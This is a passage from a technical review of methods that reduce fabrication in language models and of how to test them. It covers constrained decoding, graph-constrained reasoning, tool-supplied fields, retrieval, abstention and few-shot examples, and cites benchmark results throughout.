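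The model knows the right answer. Assume, for illustration, that without limits it would reply "ISO 4762" 90% of the time, "ISO 7380-1" 5%, "none of these" 2% and "ISO 4014" 1%. The other 2% are unlisted ISO numbers that start with digits other than 4 and 7. Assume also that "ISO", "none" and each digit are single tokens. Generation then runs as follows:

1. Every permitted reply starts with "ISO" or "none". The model gives "ISO" a probability of 98%, and the software picks it.
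2. The next token must be "4" or "7". The software blocks all other digits and rescales the two that remain so that they add up to 100%. "4" gets about 95%, almost entirely because the model is heading for 4762.
3. The only listed code that starts with "4" continues with "0". The model gives "7" a probability of 99% and "0" about 1%, but the software blocks "7", so "0" rises to 100%.
4. The remaining digits are forced, and the output is "ISO 4014".

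The output is valid but wrong. Without "none of these" as an allowed reply, every possible output would have been wrong. But allowing that reply is not enough, because the model has to start it at the first token, before the software has blocked anything. The table compares this process with one that generates a whole reply, checks it and retries until a reply passes.

| Reply | No limits | Constrained decoding | Check and retry |
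|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 4762 (correct but unlisted) | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| ISO 4014 | 1% | 93% | 12.5% |
| ISO 7380-1 | 5% | 5% | 62.5% |
| None of these | 2% | 2% | 25% |
| Other unlisted numbers | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Checking whole replies preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted ones, so "none of these" comes up far more often, but it would take 12.5 attempts on average to get a permitted reply. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, call token-by-token blocking myopic because the software does not account for where a permitted token leads. More careful methods are meant to match the proportions in the last column. With a complicated grammar they can only approximate those proportions, but with a short list a program can compute the probability of each complete entry.

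A simpler precaution is to put the list in the prompt and explain when to reply "none of these". The model can then detect that ISO 4762 is missing before it generates "ISO".

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking tokens cannot lower expected accuracy under certain conditions. Let Z_t be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at step t. The software divides the probability of each permitted token by Z_t, so for a correct answer of T tokens

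P(correct, with limits) = P(correct, without limits) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T)

No Z_t exceeds 1, so the probability of the correct answer stays the same or rises. The proof assumes that the prompt and any earlier reasoning are the same in both cases, and that the limits permit the correct answer. The last assumption fails for the missing screw, so the probability of naming the right standard falls from 90% to zero.

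### Graph-constrained reasoning

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, applied the same blocking to a knowledge graph. The permitted outputs are paths, or chains of linked facts, instead of codes. The method works in five steps:

1. A program finds the question's entities in the graph and collects every path of up to two links that starts from them.
2. It writes each path as a line of text and stores the lines in a prefix tree, in which lines with the same beginning share a branch.
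3. A small language model, trained for this task, writes a path. At each step the software permits only tokens that continue a branch of the tree.
4. When the path is complete, the blocking stops and the model freely writes a suggested answer.
5. The small model produces ten paths with answers in this way, and a larger general model reads them and writes the final answer, also without limits.

The small model cannot write a path that is absent from the graph. It can still pick an irrelevant one, and the final answer does not have to match any path.

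Without the limits, the model could answer correctly but give invented reasons. Asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, it correctly answered Mobile, Alabama, but its path gave his birthplace as Tampa. With the limits, the path led to Mobile.

Luo and colleagues report that with the limits in place, all the paths behind correct answers existed in the graph. When they removed the limits on Complex WebQuestions, a set of questions that need several facts, only 48.1% of the paths behind correct answers existed in the graph, but the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. On the simpler WebQuestionsSP, the limits increased both percentages.

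Even a genuine path may not prove the answer. When asked for the wife of the historian Niall Ferguson, the system followed a link from him to a son and another from the son to his mother. Its answer was right, but two people can have a child together without being married.

The results also show that valid paths help little if they aren't relevant to the question. With the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B choosing the paths and ChatGPT writing the final answers, the system found a correct answer to 92.7% of the questions in WebQuestionsSP. With an untrained Llama 3.1 8B under the same limits, it found one for only 28.3%. ChatGPT alone scored 59.3%. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that giving ChatGPT real but irrelevant facts was worse than giving it none.

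### Do format limits impair reasoning?

Setups that enforce limits often also require the model to answer in JSON, a format of named fields that software can read easily. Researchers disagree about whether such requirements make models reason worse. The recent studies measured accuracy on reasoning tasks, not fabrication, but the question still matters for a fabrication test. A structured arm might give fewer correct answers because of its format rather than its knowledge.

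*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports the largest losses. On 100 hard mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% correct when it had to put its reasoning and answer into a detailed JSON form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, going from 89.3% to 88.7%. A prompt that asked for the same details in ordinary prose lowered Haiku's score by only eight points, so the extra instructions explain a small part of the loss.

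Much of Haiku's loss came from replies cut off by the length limit. The limit does not fully explain the losses in other models, since GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the limit. Most of these tests only requested JSON in the prompt and did not block any tokens, so they are evidence against demanding formats, not against constrained decoding.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of constrained decoding. They gave ten models tasks in four formats, with and without constrained decoding. In the six open-weight models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt only requested a format.

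One of those models was Haiku 4.5, whose mathematics score rose by one to three points with JSON. This seems to contradict Fan's result, but Lee and colleagues used simple forms with room for reasoning and an answer, while Fan's took 1,774 characters to describe and required several kinds of analysis. Fan also used only problems of the highest difficulty. A plausible reading is that JSON itself doesn't lower Haiku's score, but a long form on a hard problem does.

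Nguyen and colleagues argue that constrained decoding can improve accuracy. One of their tasks asked models to join the last letters of four names. With the prompt and preceding reasoning held constant, enforcing the answer format and a length of exactly four letters raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9%. Across their letter tasks, limits on the content of the answer raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. However, every correct answer satisfied these limits, so the experiments didn't test limits based on an incomplete list.

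These findings are reasonably consistent. Asking a model to reason inside a complicated form can hurt, blocking tokens usually does little further harm, and a limit that excludes only wrong answers can help. One exception is GPT-5.4 nano, which lost 59 points in mathematics when the software enforced XML, because it wrote placeholders instead of solving the problems. It had no such trouble with JSON. Testers should therefore try the format they plan to use on every model.

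The safest design lets the model reason freely, then restricts only the field that holds the identifier. Lee and colleagues had open-weight models answer first and reformat the answer in a second step. Accuracy was significantly higher than with a single step in 42 of 72 comparisons and lower in two. In Fan's tests, reasoning before formatting recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

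### Values that only a tool can supply

A typed result is a record with fixed fields that accept only certain kinds of value. In the strictest arrangement, a field accepts only what a tool has returned. To fill in the standard for a screw, the model has to call a lookup tool, and the software copies the result into the record together with its source. This prevents the model from entering an invented standard such as "ISO 4762-3". But if the model looks up "button head screw" by mistake, the record will contain the wrong standard, ISO 7380-1, with a valid source.

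Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *PEN-STACK*, built such a system for genome writing, the insertion of whole genes into human DNA. It has 22 tools that estimate, for example, how safe a site is or how many unintended sites an enzyme might alter. Each result comes with its source and the limits within which the tool applies. Outside those limits, the tool returns "unknown".

The researchers wrote 40 planning tasks that each required the same six quantities, for a total of 240 quantities per model. They ran three models under three conditions: without tools, without tools but with an instruction not to fabricate, and with tools.

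| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 120B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated, no tools | 98.8% | 100% | 97.1% |
| Fabricated, no tools but instructed | 0 of 240 | 0 of 240 | 5 of 240 |
| Fabricated, with tools | 0 of 240 | 0 of 240 | 0 of 240 |
| Resolved through a tool | 81% | 84% | 27% |
| Filled with a number from a tool | 54% | 59% | 20% |

"Resolved" includes cases where the tool returned "unknown". The tools in the version tested could supply only four of the six quantities, so no model could fill more than 67% of the fields with numbers. Nemotron reached that maximum on 34 of the 40 tasks, Haiku on 30 and Qwen on one. Qwen called tools about as often as the others but rarely completed a plan.

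The researchers conclude that tools remove fabrication and that prompting cannot guarantee this, but their definition of fabrication favours the tools. They count a quantity as fabricated if the model states it as fact and no tool call produced it. This is reasonable for quantities that a model cannot work out, but it means that a model without tools can only fabricate or abstain, and even a correct number would count as fabricated. The first prompt also told the models to fill in all six fields, which helps explain fabrication rates close to 100%.

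With tools, the count of fabricated numbers was zero, which reflects both the design and the models' behaviour. The design keeps unsupported numbers out of typed results, which the researchers describe as true by construction. The models could still have added their own numbers to their replies, but an audit of all 40 tasks found none. The audit is evidence of how the models behave, but the sample is small, so a count of zero doesn't rule out some fabrication.

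The fairest comparison is between the tools and the instruction. They differed by only five fabricated quantities out of 240, all from the smallest model. The tools produced much more useful output, giving Haiku and Nemotron numbers for more than half of the fields, whereas the instruction could at best make the models abstain. The experiment is therefore better evidence that tools supply answers than that they are needed to prevent fabrication. None of the three models was a frontier model at the time, and the developers wrote the tasks, prompts and scoring rules themselves.

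Mahaboob Ali and colleagues say that the guarantee covers where a number came from, not whether it is accurate. One of their models predicts how strongly an inserted gene will be active. On test data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.57 with measured activity, but the correlation was only about 0.16 for a comparable model using the coarser data that the service normally uses. Another score ranked BMI1, a gene that can drive leukaemia, among the best 0.1% of sites for an insertion, and the researchers had to add a list of known dangerous sites to catch it.

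A better test would compare every arm's numbers with measured outcomes. A confidently wrong tool would then lose points, which cannot happen when the score depends only on the source.

### Building and maintaining the knowledge

All of these methods require someone to build the knowledge and keep it up to date. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) lists maintaining high-quality structured knowledge among the field's open problems. The work is slow even for a small collection. For PEN-STACK, the researchers extracted about 45 records of how efficiently different enzymes insert genes, each with a reference and a verbatim quotation. Three of the nine source studies supply 34 of the records, so careful curation did not produce broad coverage.

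Public graphs avoid much of this labour, but their owners may stop maintaining them. Luo and colleagues ran their main tests on Freebase, a general knowledge graph that, as Wagner and colleagues note, closed in 2016. A path in Freebase may describe a marriage or job that ended years ago. A directory of food pantries goes out of date even faster, because opening hours change.

A model may use parametric knowledge to supply a fact missing from the prompt, rightly or wrongly, but it cannot return a correct code that is missing from an enforced list. Before the test, the tester should calculate what share of the correct answers the list contains, because accuracy on requests that have an answer cannot exceed that share. When the answer is missing from the list, the expected reply is "none of these".

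Errors in the data are harder to notice than gaps. If a code is mistyped in the data, an enforced limit accepts the mistyped code and blocks the correct one. When the facts are in the prompt instead, a model may notice the mistake, though models differ in how they react to wrong facts. The rules around the data can also fail. In PEN-STACK, if a request misspells the name of a condition, the software drops the condition without warning and may approve a design that violates it.

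A tester can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of entries against the original documents. In a narrow field such as fastener standards, this may take an afternoon. The result is best reported alongside the fabrication rate, because an arm that never invents a code will still give users wrong codes if 5% of the entries in its list are wrong.

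## Why the same approach helps one model and harms another

Suppose a tester gives two models the same catalogue page and asks which standard covers hexagon socket head cap screws. If the first model can answer "ISO 4762" without the page, the page can't improve its answer, and an outdated page may lead it to a wrong one. The second model can't produce the number unaided, so the page can help if the model extracts the number correctly.

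Four properties of a model can change the effect of an approach in this way, and a tester can measure each one separately:

| Property | Questions to ask | What to supply | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it already knows | All of them | Nothing | Correct answers |
| How well it uses supplied text | Those it gets wrong unaided | A passage with the answer | Correct answers |
| How readily it abstains | Those it gets wrong unaided | Related passages without the answer | Abstentions and fabrications |
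| How it weighs its knowledge against the context | Those it gets right unaided | A passage with a false answer | Switches to the false answer |

The instructions should stay the same throughout, since wording alone can change how often a model declines to answer or relies on a document. Most of the relevant studies measure accuracy and do not count fabrications separately.

### What the model already knows

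Retrieval helps most with facts that a model lacks. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, it clearly improved answers about obscure people and things, while for popular ones the models did about as well from memory. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, found a sharper contrast when they tested whether models could write valid calls to APIs, the functions through which programs use a service. For rarely used APIs, documentation raised GPT-4o's share of valid calls from 38.6% to 47.9%. For common ones, documentation from a poor search system lowered the share of valid calls by 39 points. The researchers then fetched documentation only when an index of real APIs or the model's own confidence suggested it was needed, which improved GPT-4o's overall result by 8.2 points.

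The same contrast appears between models when one of them has already been trained on the subject. In *A Generalizable Framework for Building Executable Domain-Specific LLMs under Data Scarcity*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to help engineers use software that simulates semiconductor devices. They trained it on 1.5 million questions and answers that another model had generated from manuals and textbooks. They then asked this model and two general ones 264 questions, with and without passages retrieved from the same kinds of documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

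| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6 | 58.0 | +33.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0 | 67.0 | +17.0 |
| Specialised 8B model | 85.6 | 64.0 | −21.6 |

Retrieval narrowed the spread of the three models' scores from 61 points to nine, which suggests that the retrieved passages largely determined the answers. The general models improved, but the specialised one lost at least a quarter of its previously correct answers.

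When asked for the equations behind two kinds of simulation, the specialised model wrote out both without retrieval. With retrieval, it replied only that they were "equation 36" and "equation 38", numbers it had copied from a manual. Wang and colleagues attribute such copying to the model's small size, but the general Llama 3.1 8B is just as small and gained 33 points with retrieval. The specialised training is a more likely cause. A variant trained on part of the same data cited "Equation 12" and "Equation 48" with no documents in its context. The training may also have weakened the model's ability to use passages, because the sample questions in the training data included no passages.

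### Gains and losses in small models

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) measured the benefits and harms of retrieval separately. The main experiment used SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Each model answered 1,000 questions from two public sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, without documents, with the results of a vector search, and with an oracle passage.

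Call a question known if the model answers it correctly without documents, and unknown if it doesn't. By definition, accuracy without documents is 100% on known questions and 0% on unknown ones. The overall effect of adding documents is the average of the changes in the two groups, weighted by the size of each group:

net change = (share unknown × gain on unknown) + (share known × change on known)

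The 7-billion-parameter model knew 18.5% of the answers. With vector search, its accuracy rose from 0% to 8.0% on unknown questions and fell from 100% to 48.8% on known ones, a change of −51.2 points. So

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 points

The losses outweighed the gains even though most questions were unknown. To find the break-even point, let k be the share of known questions and set the gains equal to the losses:

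(1 − k) × 8.0 = k × 51.2, so k = 8.0 / (8.0 + 51.2) ≈ 13.5%

At these rates, retrieval lowers accuracy whenever the model already knows the answers to more than 13.5% of the questions. The table gives the same calculation for all three Qwen models.

| Model and documents | Known share | Gain on unknown | Change on known | Net change | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, search | 9.0% | +4.6 | −64.0 | −1.6 | 6.7% |
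| 3B, search | 13.6% | +6.2 | −53.6 | −1.9 | 10.4% |
| 7B, search | 18.5% | +8.0 | −51.2 | −3.0 | 13.5% |
| 1.5B, oracle | 9.0% | +10.0 | −57.0 | +4.0 | 14.9% |
| 3B, oracle | 13.6% | +12.8 | −45.6 | +4.9 | 21.9% |
| 7B, oracle | 18.5% | +14.6 | −41.6 | +4.2 | 26.0% |

SmolLM2 got no unknown question right under any condition. It also lost all its known answers, but there were only 11 of them.

Pandey concludes that the main obstacle is the models' poor use of text, not the search. Gains on unknown questions stayed below 15 points even with oracle passages, which supports this. But oracle passages also turned a net loss into a net gain for all three Qwen models, so search quality determined whether retrieval was worthwhile.

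Pandey also argues that the mere presence of documents causes the harm in the two smaller Qwen models, because their losses on known questions did not differ significantly between search results and oracle passages. But losses were 7 to 10 points smaller with oracle passages in all three models, and a test with so few known questions could easily miss a difference of that size.

The separate gain and loss rates probably exaggerate the effect of the documents. Known questions start at 100% accuracy and can only fall, while unknown ones start at 0% and can only rise. Some correct answers are lucky guesses, so any change to the prompt would make some right answers wrong and some wrong ones right. A model with a one-in-five chance of success on every question would get about 200 of 1,000 right. On a second attempt, it would appear to lose about 80% of those and gain about 20% of the others, even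 though its overall accuracy was the same. These errors cancel out in the net change but not in the break-even share. A tester can avoid them by sorting the questions in one run and measuring the starting accuracy in another.

The search could also find little, because its collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia. Judging by the paper's figures for the two sets of questions, the top five results contained the answer about a quarter of the time. (The paper's overall figure of 16.3% seems to include a third set that Pandey dropped from the main test.) The search condition therefore mostly shows what happens when retrieval fails.

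The oracle passages are doubtful too. Pandey accepted any passage that contained the wording of the answer, and found one in the 2% sample for 756 of the 1,000 questions. Many of these passages probably mention the answer only in passing. For the question "What country is the Jutland Peninsula in?", a passage about Danish football would qualify if it contained the word "Denmark". Such a passage is not sufficient context, so some of the models' failures to extract an answer may be due to inadequate passages rather than poor reading.

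Finally, Pandey scored answers by exact match, which marks a correct answer wrong if it appears inside a longer sentence. Accepting such replies would raise the 7B model's oracle score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. Exact match may also lower scores more for retrieval than for unaided answering, because models given documents are more likely to open with phrases such as "According to the context".

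Ordinary search results harmed more than one model, and under more than one prompt. On 200 questions, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 24.0% to 17.5% with vector search. The 3B Qwen model did worse with documents under three prompts, one of which included an instruction to rely on its own knowledge if the context did not help.

### How well the model uses supplied text

Two models with equal knowledge can differ in how well they use a passage. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (Kelber, Jobst and colleagues, 2026) tested two Llama models on biomedical research questions to be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

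| Model | No documents | Correct passages | Mismatched search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.4 | 62.4 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.8 | 75.6 | 45.9 |

The two models scored the same without documents, but correct passages raised the larger model's score by 11 points and did not help the smaller one. Mismatched passages, retrieved from a collection of mainly computer science and physics papers, lowered the larger model's score by 19 points and the smaller one's by 15. A model that gains more from correct passages is therefore not necessarily safer when the search fails.

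Kelber and colleagues also asked open questions that required several papers to answer. Judge models rated both models' answers slightly lower with retrieval, but the citations improved. None matched the reference citations without retrieval. With it, the models scored 18% and 25% on a combined measure of citation accuracy and completeness. A tester who cares about invented references could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about retrieval from one who cares about general quality.

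The choice of measure also explains an apparent conflict with Pandey's results. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on web text and supplied them with passages from collections of up to 20 billion tokens. On seven of nine question sets, retrieval reduced perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model considers the correct answer, more for smaller models. Accuracy, however, improved more for larger and more heavily trained models.

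In a made-up example, a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1% and a wrong answer 5%. Retrieval raises the right answer to 2%, a twentyfold increase, but the wrong answer is still more likely. A larger model starts with 20% for the right answer and 25% for the wrong one. If retrieval raises the right answer to 30%, the relative increase is much smaller, but the right answer is now the more likely one.

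Singh and colleagues describe the gain from retrieval with the formula

gain = C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · (D/10N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the search collection. The researchers fitted the other values to their results. A positive δ means that smaller models gain more, and a positive ζ means that models with less training per parameter gain more. For perplexity on Natural Questions, δ was about 0.6, so with the other terms equal, a model a tenth of the size gained about four times as much. For accuracy, δ and ζ were negative on all six multiple-choice sets. On Natural Questions, exact-match scores hardly varied, so small models' large perplexity gains did not produce many more correct answers.

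Both studies found that larger models gained more on unknown questions. They differ on the losses, partly because they tested different kinds of model. Pandey used finished assistants and told them to answer from the context, so they could refuse, ramble or follow an irrelevant passage. Singh and colleagues used models that had only been pretrained. On multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, so it could not fail by refusing or using the wrong format.

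Their results also show that a document in the training data is not necessarily "known" to the model. Retrieval kept 72% to 92% of its perplexity benefit even when the passages came from text the model had already trained on.

Structured knowledge requires similar skills. Even with tools, the smallest model in the PEN-STACK tests rarely completed a plan.

### How readily the model abstains

Suppose two models don't know the standards for 100 obscure parts. The first invents an answer every time, and the second always abstains. Retrieval finds the right passage for 60 parts, and both models use it correctly. For the other 40, the first model still invents every answer, while the second invents ten because the retrieved text looks relevant. Fabrications fall from 100 to 40 in the first model and rise from zero to ten in the second, although both gain 60 correct answers.

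The figures are invented, but real models do differ in this way. In the *Sufficient Context* study, retrieval made Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstain much less often but hardly changed how often GPT-4o did. By contrast, permission to abstain, whether in an instruction or an example, can greatly reduce fabrication in a model that guesses but has none to reduce in a model that already abstains.

A model's size poorly predicts how often it abstains. When Pandey gave Qwen models an oracle passage, refusals made up 20% of the 1.5B model's failures, 7% of the 3B's and 24% of the 7B's. The 7B model refused to answer nearly a fifth of all questions. Pandey suspects that differences in the models' training explain the pattern.

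The 3B model once replied that it could not determine from the context who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, although the passage contained Andrew Lloyd Webber's name. If the passage named him without saying he wrote the music, the refusal was reasonable, because the model was prompted to answer from the context. Exact-match scoring gives zero to both a refusal and an invented name. Retrieval could therefore lower both a model's accuracy and its fabrication rate, but Pandey's figures would show only the drop in accuracy.

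### How the model weighs its knowledge against the context

When a document contradicts a model's own answer, some models follow the document far more often than others. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured this with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and place names. The models answered each question first without a document, then with one that contained either the correct answer or an altered one. The first column of figures covers cases where the model was right and the document wrong, and the second covers the reverse.

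| Model | Followed a false document | Followed a correct document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones almost twice as often as Opus did. A model can therefore resist false documents without resisting useful corrections.

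The models were more likely to adopt a document's answer when they had assigned a low probability to their own answer, and less likely when the two answers were far apart. For example, GPT-4o gave a drug's maximum daily dose as 20 mg, when the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted 45 mg from an altered document but rejected 300 mg. A catalogue with slightly wrong dimensions is therefore more likely to mislead a model than one with absurd values.

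These models are old, but newer ones also follow false documents, and as the *RAG-Stress* tests showed, the prompt affects how often.

In the master's thesis *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro ran a similar test with structured knowledge, using 1,462 questions from WebQuestionsSP, each with its own knowledge graph. Dell'Oro replaced the answers in the graphs with false ones at four levels, from slightly altered names to meaningless strings of characters. GPT-4.1-nano answered all the questions, and the larger GPT-4.1 answered 86 of them.

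Two methods fetched facts from the graph. Graph-constrained reasoning lets a small model write only paths that exist in the graph. In Reasoning on Graphs, a small model proposes a chain of link types, such as "born in" followed by "located in", and a program looks up the matching paths. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer although it had answered correctly without the graph. It includes only questions for which the method had found a path to the false answer.

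| Alteration | Constrained, nano | Constrained, GPT-4.1 | Reasoning on Graphs, nano | Reasoning on Graphs, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 72% | 72% | 57% | 53% |
| Significant | 59% | 76% | 46% | 49% |
| Comical | 69% | 73% | 50% | 51% |
| Meaningless string | 28% | 50% | 8% | 16% |

The choice of method affected how often the altered answers were adopted more than the choice of model did. Constrained reasoning found more paths to those answers and led both models to adopt them more often. This helps when the graph is right, but it also makes the models more likely to repeat the graph's errors. GPT-4.1, the larger model, was not clearly more resistant, and with constrained reasoning it repeated meaningless strings more often than nano did. The prompts told the models to use the supplied facts, and GPT-4.1 may have followed that instruction more closely. With only 86 questions,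 its true rate of repeating those strings could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%.

Many replies matched neither the true answer nor the false one. With constrained reasoning, this happened in 26% of nano's replies after slight alterations and 55% with meaningless strings. A test of fabrication would need to separate inventions from refusals, but Dell'Oro does not say how many of these replies were of each kind.

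With the original graphs, constrained reasoning raised nano's accuracy from 58% to 87% and GPT-4.1's from 76% to 88%, so the less accurate model gained more. Both gains are probably overstated. Dell'Oro checked 100 unaided answers that had been scored as wrong and found that 44 were correct but did not match an incomplete or mistaken answer key. The thesis also misquotes *ClashEval*, giving 31.3% as GPT-4o's rate of following false documents when it is Claude 3 Opus's rate.

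### Why examples help some models more than others

Few-shot examples rarely supply missing facts, so their benefit depends largely on whether the model already understands the task and the answer format. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested 12 open-weight models on two classification tasks in Ukrainian: assigning 204 news texts to seven topics and predicting the outcomes of 196 court cases. Two models gave unusable output, leaving ten.

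On the news task, the effect of examples ranged from −2.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B to +47.5 for Mistral 7B and averaged about +24. On the legal task, it ranged from −1.0 to +9.7 and averaged +3.4. The losses are too small to show that examples harmed any model. Llama's losses amount to five news texts and two legal cases.

The examples seem to have helped Mistral by correcting the format of its answers. Without them it scored 6.9%, below the roughly 14% expected from random guessing among seven topics, so it was probably replying in the wrong form or misreading the labels.

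Ovcharov also looked for an explanation inside the models. Examples change a model's internal activity, and one theory is that they do harm by disrupting it. Because any long prompt changes this activity, Ovcharov measured the change caused by random text of the same length and subtracted it. In Llama 3.3 70B, random text caused 79% as much change as the examples did, which suggests that the model made little use of the examples' content.

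Across the ten models, the remaining change had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the gain in news accuracy, so models that responded more to the content of the examples tended to benefit more. This evidence is weak because the correlation drops to 0.50 without one model, Granite 8B, and because random text lacks the grammar and normal word patterns of real examples as well as their meaning.

Accuracy without examples is a simpler measure and predicts the gains at least as well. Its rank correlation with the gain is about −0.75 in the same ten models, so models with lower starting scores tended to improve more. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a low starting score leaves more room to improve and the starting score is also used to calculate the gain. With ten models, neither correlation can establish a cause.

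The random-text control is still useful for testing fabrication. Ovcharov applied it only to internal activity, but a tester could also score the replies. Random text would then serve as a crude placebo context, with the same length and form as the real examples but without their useful content. If it changes the fabrication rate as much as the real examples do, the examples' content is probably not the cause of the change.

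*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger group of 28 models, all now old. The paper tested default reasoning, which draws reasonable conclusions from rules that have exceptions. For example, if birds fly and Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to infer that Tweety flies, unless Tweety turns out to be a penguin. The models answered "yes" or "no", so guessing would score 50%.

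The ten models that scored below 60% without examples all improved with them, by 15 points on average. The other 18 started above 75% and gained less than two points on average, and six of them got worse. Claude 3 Haiku rose 25 points from 51%, while Claude 3 Opus fell seven points from 97%. Some of the weakest models had scored far below chance, which suggests that they had misunderstood the question and that the examples corrected this.

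High scores leave little room for improvement, but that does not explain every loss. Models trained to reason at length have lost accuracy when given worked reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B started at 87% and lost ten points with examples, yet worked examples helped it with school mathematics in the tests by Pushkin and colleagues. A model's response to examples on one task is therefore a poor guide to its response on another. The same applies to retrieval, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 33 points on chip simulation and lowered it by 6.5 in Pandey's test.

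## What direct comparisons have found

Few studies test two or more of the approaches on the same items, and most of those measure accuracy instead of counting fabrications. Their results do not support a single ranking, because few-shot examples did best when a model had learned the facts but not how to answer, while outside material did best when it lacked the facts.

### Retrieval against examples

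The widest gap in favour of examples comes from a test in *OnionEval* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) of whether small models can judge a statement inside a story. In the story, Mike is reading a book that says tulips are generally black, but he thinks they are generally purple. The model has to reply "yes" if Mike is right and "no" if he is wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct replies.

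| Added to the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved facts | 5.42 | 7.01 |
| One example | 2.62 | 15.34 |
| Three examples | 13.70 | 49.88 |
| Five examples | 19.49 | 66.01 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.94 | 69.45 |

The 8B model scored nine times as high with five examples as with retrieval, probably because the examples taught it how to answer rather than facts. When Sun and colleagues showed it only the statement, without the story, it judged 98.5% of statements correctly. With the story and no help it scored 0.15%, while random replies of "yes" and "no" would score about 50%. Nearly every reply must have been either the wrong word or in the wrong form, both of which the researchers counted as errors.

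The prompt made such errors more likely. It contained instructions to think step by step but also to reply only "yes" or "no", and the software cut replies off after 32 tokens. A model that began to reason could run out of space before it answered, and examples with one-word answers would correct that. The examples might also reveal the answer, because if every item follows the published template, Mike always holds the true opinion, and a model that copied "yes" from the examples would always be right.

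Sun and colleagues blame weak reasoning. That may be part of the cause, since Llama 3.1 70B scored 89% without examples. But the scores alone do not show whether a model reasoned badly or answered in the wrong format. Counting off-format replies would have helped, as would a random-text control like the one Ovcharov used.

Retrieval had little chance to help the 8B model, because it added facts the model almost always knew. It may have harmed the 3B model. The paper gives two starting scores for that model, 0.9% in a table and 23.92% in the text. The higher score is more likely to be correct, because another score in the paper implies an average of 21% across the two versions of the story. If so, retrieval lowered accuracy by more than 18 points, and even five examples left accuracy slightly lower than with no help.

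Retrieval did better in a task that depends on definitions. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models 2,076 sentences from reports on cyberattacks. The models had to name the techniques each sentence described, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Every prompt listed all 211 techniques, so every condition already included structured knowledge. The measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of named techniques that are correct) with recall (the share of correct techniques that the model named).

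Adding three examples to the prompt raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.05 in three models and by less than 0.01 in three others, and had no consistent effect in the seventh. Ryan and colleagues tested retrieval only on Llama 3.1 70B, in a prompt that also had three examples. With five retrieved definitions for each sentence, the model scored 0.32, compared with at most 0.21 without retrieval. No other model exceeded 0.22. The researchers acknowledge that the settings of these runs differed, but the gain is larger than any they got from changing the prompt.

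Even with retrieval, precision was only 0.27, so nearly three-quarters of the techniques the model named were wrong. The list in the prompt did not prevent unsupported choices. For example, in a run without retrieval, Llama 3.1 70B labelled a sentence about evading detection "Hijack Execution Flow", although the annotators had found no technique in it.

### Documentation against solved cases

Wang, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *DomAgent*, come closest to testing the approaches both separately and together. They asked models to write code and gave them facts from a knowledge graph of software documentation, a similar task with working code (a "solved case"), or both. One set of tasks used public data science libraries. The other involved reading and writing 776 vehicle signals that only a truck maker's internal documents describe. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which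 the model's first program passed the tests.

| Task and model | Baseline | Graph facts | Solved case | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data science, Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | 31.4 | 34.8 | 37.4 |
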